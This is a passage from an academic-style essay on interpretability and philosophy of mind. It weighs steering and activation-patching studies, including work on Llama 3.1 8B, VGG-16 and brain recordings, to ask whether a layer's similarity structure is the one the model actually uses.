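Cacioli concludes that the layer with the clearest structure is not the one that has the most influence on the model's output. The table supports a weaker version of this claim. Random vectors also had less effect at later layers, and activations in the residual stream usually grow with depth, so the later edits were probably smaller relative to the activations they changed. Measured against random vectors, the effect at layer 23 was about half that at layer 5, rather than a tenth. The vector also raised confidence at layer 5 but lowered it at layer 8. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that the best-matching layer is the most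 influential one, but it covers only one model and one kind of judgment.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found a much closer link between a layer and a model's answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 over questions with the same correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. The output probabilities also formed a loop, because the model gave neighbouring days most of the probability that it didn't give the correct day.

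The researchers measured the distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q, by

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

adding up small steps along the loop. These distances correlated at 0.99 with distances along the loop of activations, but at 0.89 with straight-line distances between activations. For months the figures were 0.89 and 0.53, and for people's ages, which lie along an open curve, 0.999 and 0.36.

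The researchers then replaced the activation at layer 28 with 50 points on a path from one answer to another, following either the curve or a straight line. Along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the intermediate days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Across four tasks, the straight path's outputs were also about 2.8 times further from the model's normal outputs, on average, than the curve's were. The researchers also searched for activations that would produce an orderly sequence of outputs, and the path they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did.

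This is good evidence that the model uses the arrangement at layer 28. It also suggests that a test based on straight-line distances could reject a layer whose distances along the curve fit the judgments very well. But layer 28 has only four layers after it, so a close link with the output is not very surprising, and an earlier layer might show one too. Like the experiments that inject concepts to test introspection, the intervention moved one activation through an existing arrangement without changing the arrangement. The answers were also days and months rather than judgments of similarity.

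### Brain activity in place of a layer

In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) replaced a network's activations with brain activity. They argued that if a brain region corresponds to a layer, the region's activity should be able to replace the layer's. They fitted a linear mapping from brain activity to the activations of VGG-16, an image classifier, and tested the mapping on images they had not used to fit it.

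Correlations usually pair early visual areas with early layers and late areas with late layers. But when Sexton and Love fed brain activity into a classifier's layers to drive its output, activity from every region worked best at the later layers. This was true even for V1 in human scans, and for both V4 and a later area, IT, in macaque recordings. Sexton and Love think that late areas send category information back to early ones. The macaque recordings fit this, because changes in overall firing passed first from V4 to IT, while category information seemed to pass first from IT to V4.

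In this study, match and use clearly give different answers. But the study tested how VGG-16 uses translated brain activity, which may not resemble how the brain uses its own activity. The translation could also enlarge some differences and shrink others, and the output was a label. The results are therefore better evidence of where category information is available than of which area's similarities people experience.

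### Unnatural activations and repairs

An edit can produce activations that no stimulus would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r, and we combine the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). The result, (r, r), lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre, even though both coordinates came from natural activations. In tests on real networks, three common kinds of intervention also moved activations away from their natural range.

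Such a change doesn't undermine a claim about the output if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead if it activates a normally silent pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a demonstration that an edit can produce the expected answer through a dormant pathway, and a dispute about how common this is. The toy network's swap avoids the problem by using only activations that real pictures produce. Shrinking colour doesn't avoid it, because no picture produces the activation (0.75, 0). Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training their interventions to stay closer to natural activations.

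Later layers can also transform an edit or undo it. If we add δ to the stream x, the change at the next layer is

δ + f(x + δ) − f(x)

where f is what the block computes. If the block's response cancels δ, nothing reaches the output. Sexton and Love found that the later stages of their network tended to remove added noise. In *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), edits made one or two layers earlier reached layer 10 of the GPT-OSS model at least as large as an edit made there directly, but pointing in different directions (with cosines of 0.81 and 0.65). Their effect on the next layer collapsed or changed sign.

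Judgments may therefore stay the same either because later processing is insensitive to the altered similarities or because it responds to them and corrects them. Recording what the next block computes would help distinguish these cases, because a block can cancel a change only if it responds to that change.

### When the judgments stay the same

Suppose a researcher rules out repairs, as we can for the toy network, where shrinking colour at the first layer never affects the output. The two views then predict the same output but can disagree about the quality space. On the view that use matters, the change makes no difference to the space, but a theorist who thinks that unused structure counts can say that the red apple's quality has changed in a way that cannot affect the output.

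Neither more trials nor a different similarity question would help, because every behavioural measure depends on the output. Paßler and Doerig get past this limit only by assuming that reports normally follow experience. Each person's own case supports that assumption for people. Applying it to a network means assuming that any qualities the network has show up in its outputs, which a defender of unused structure denies.
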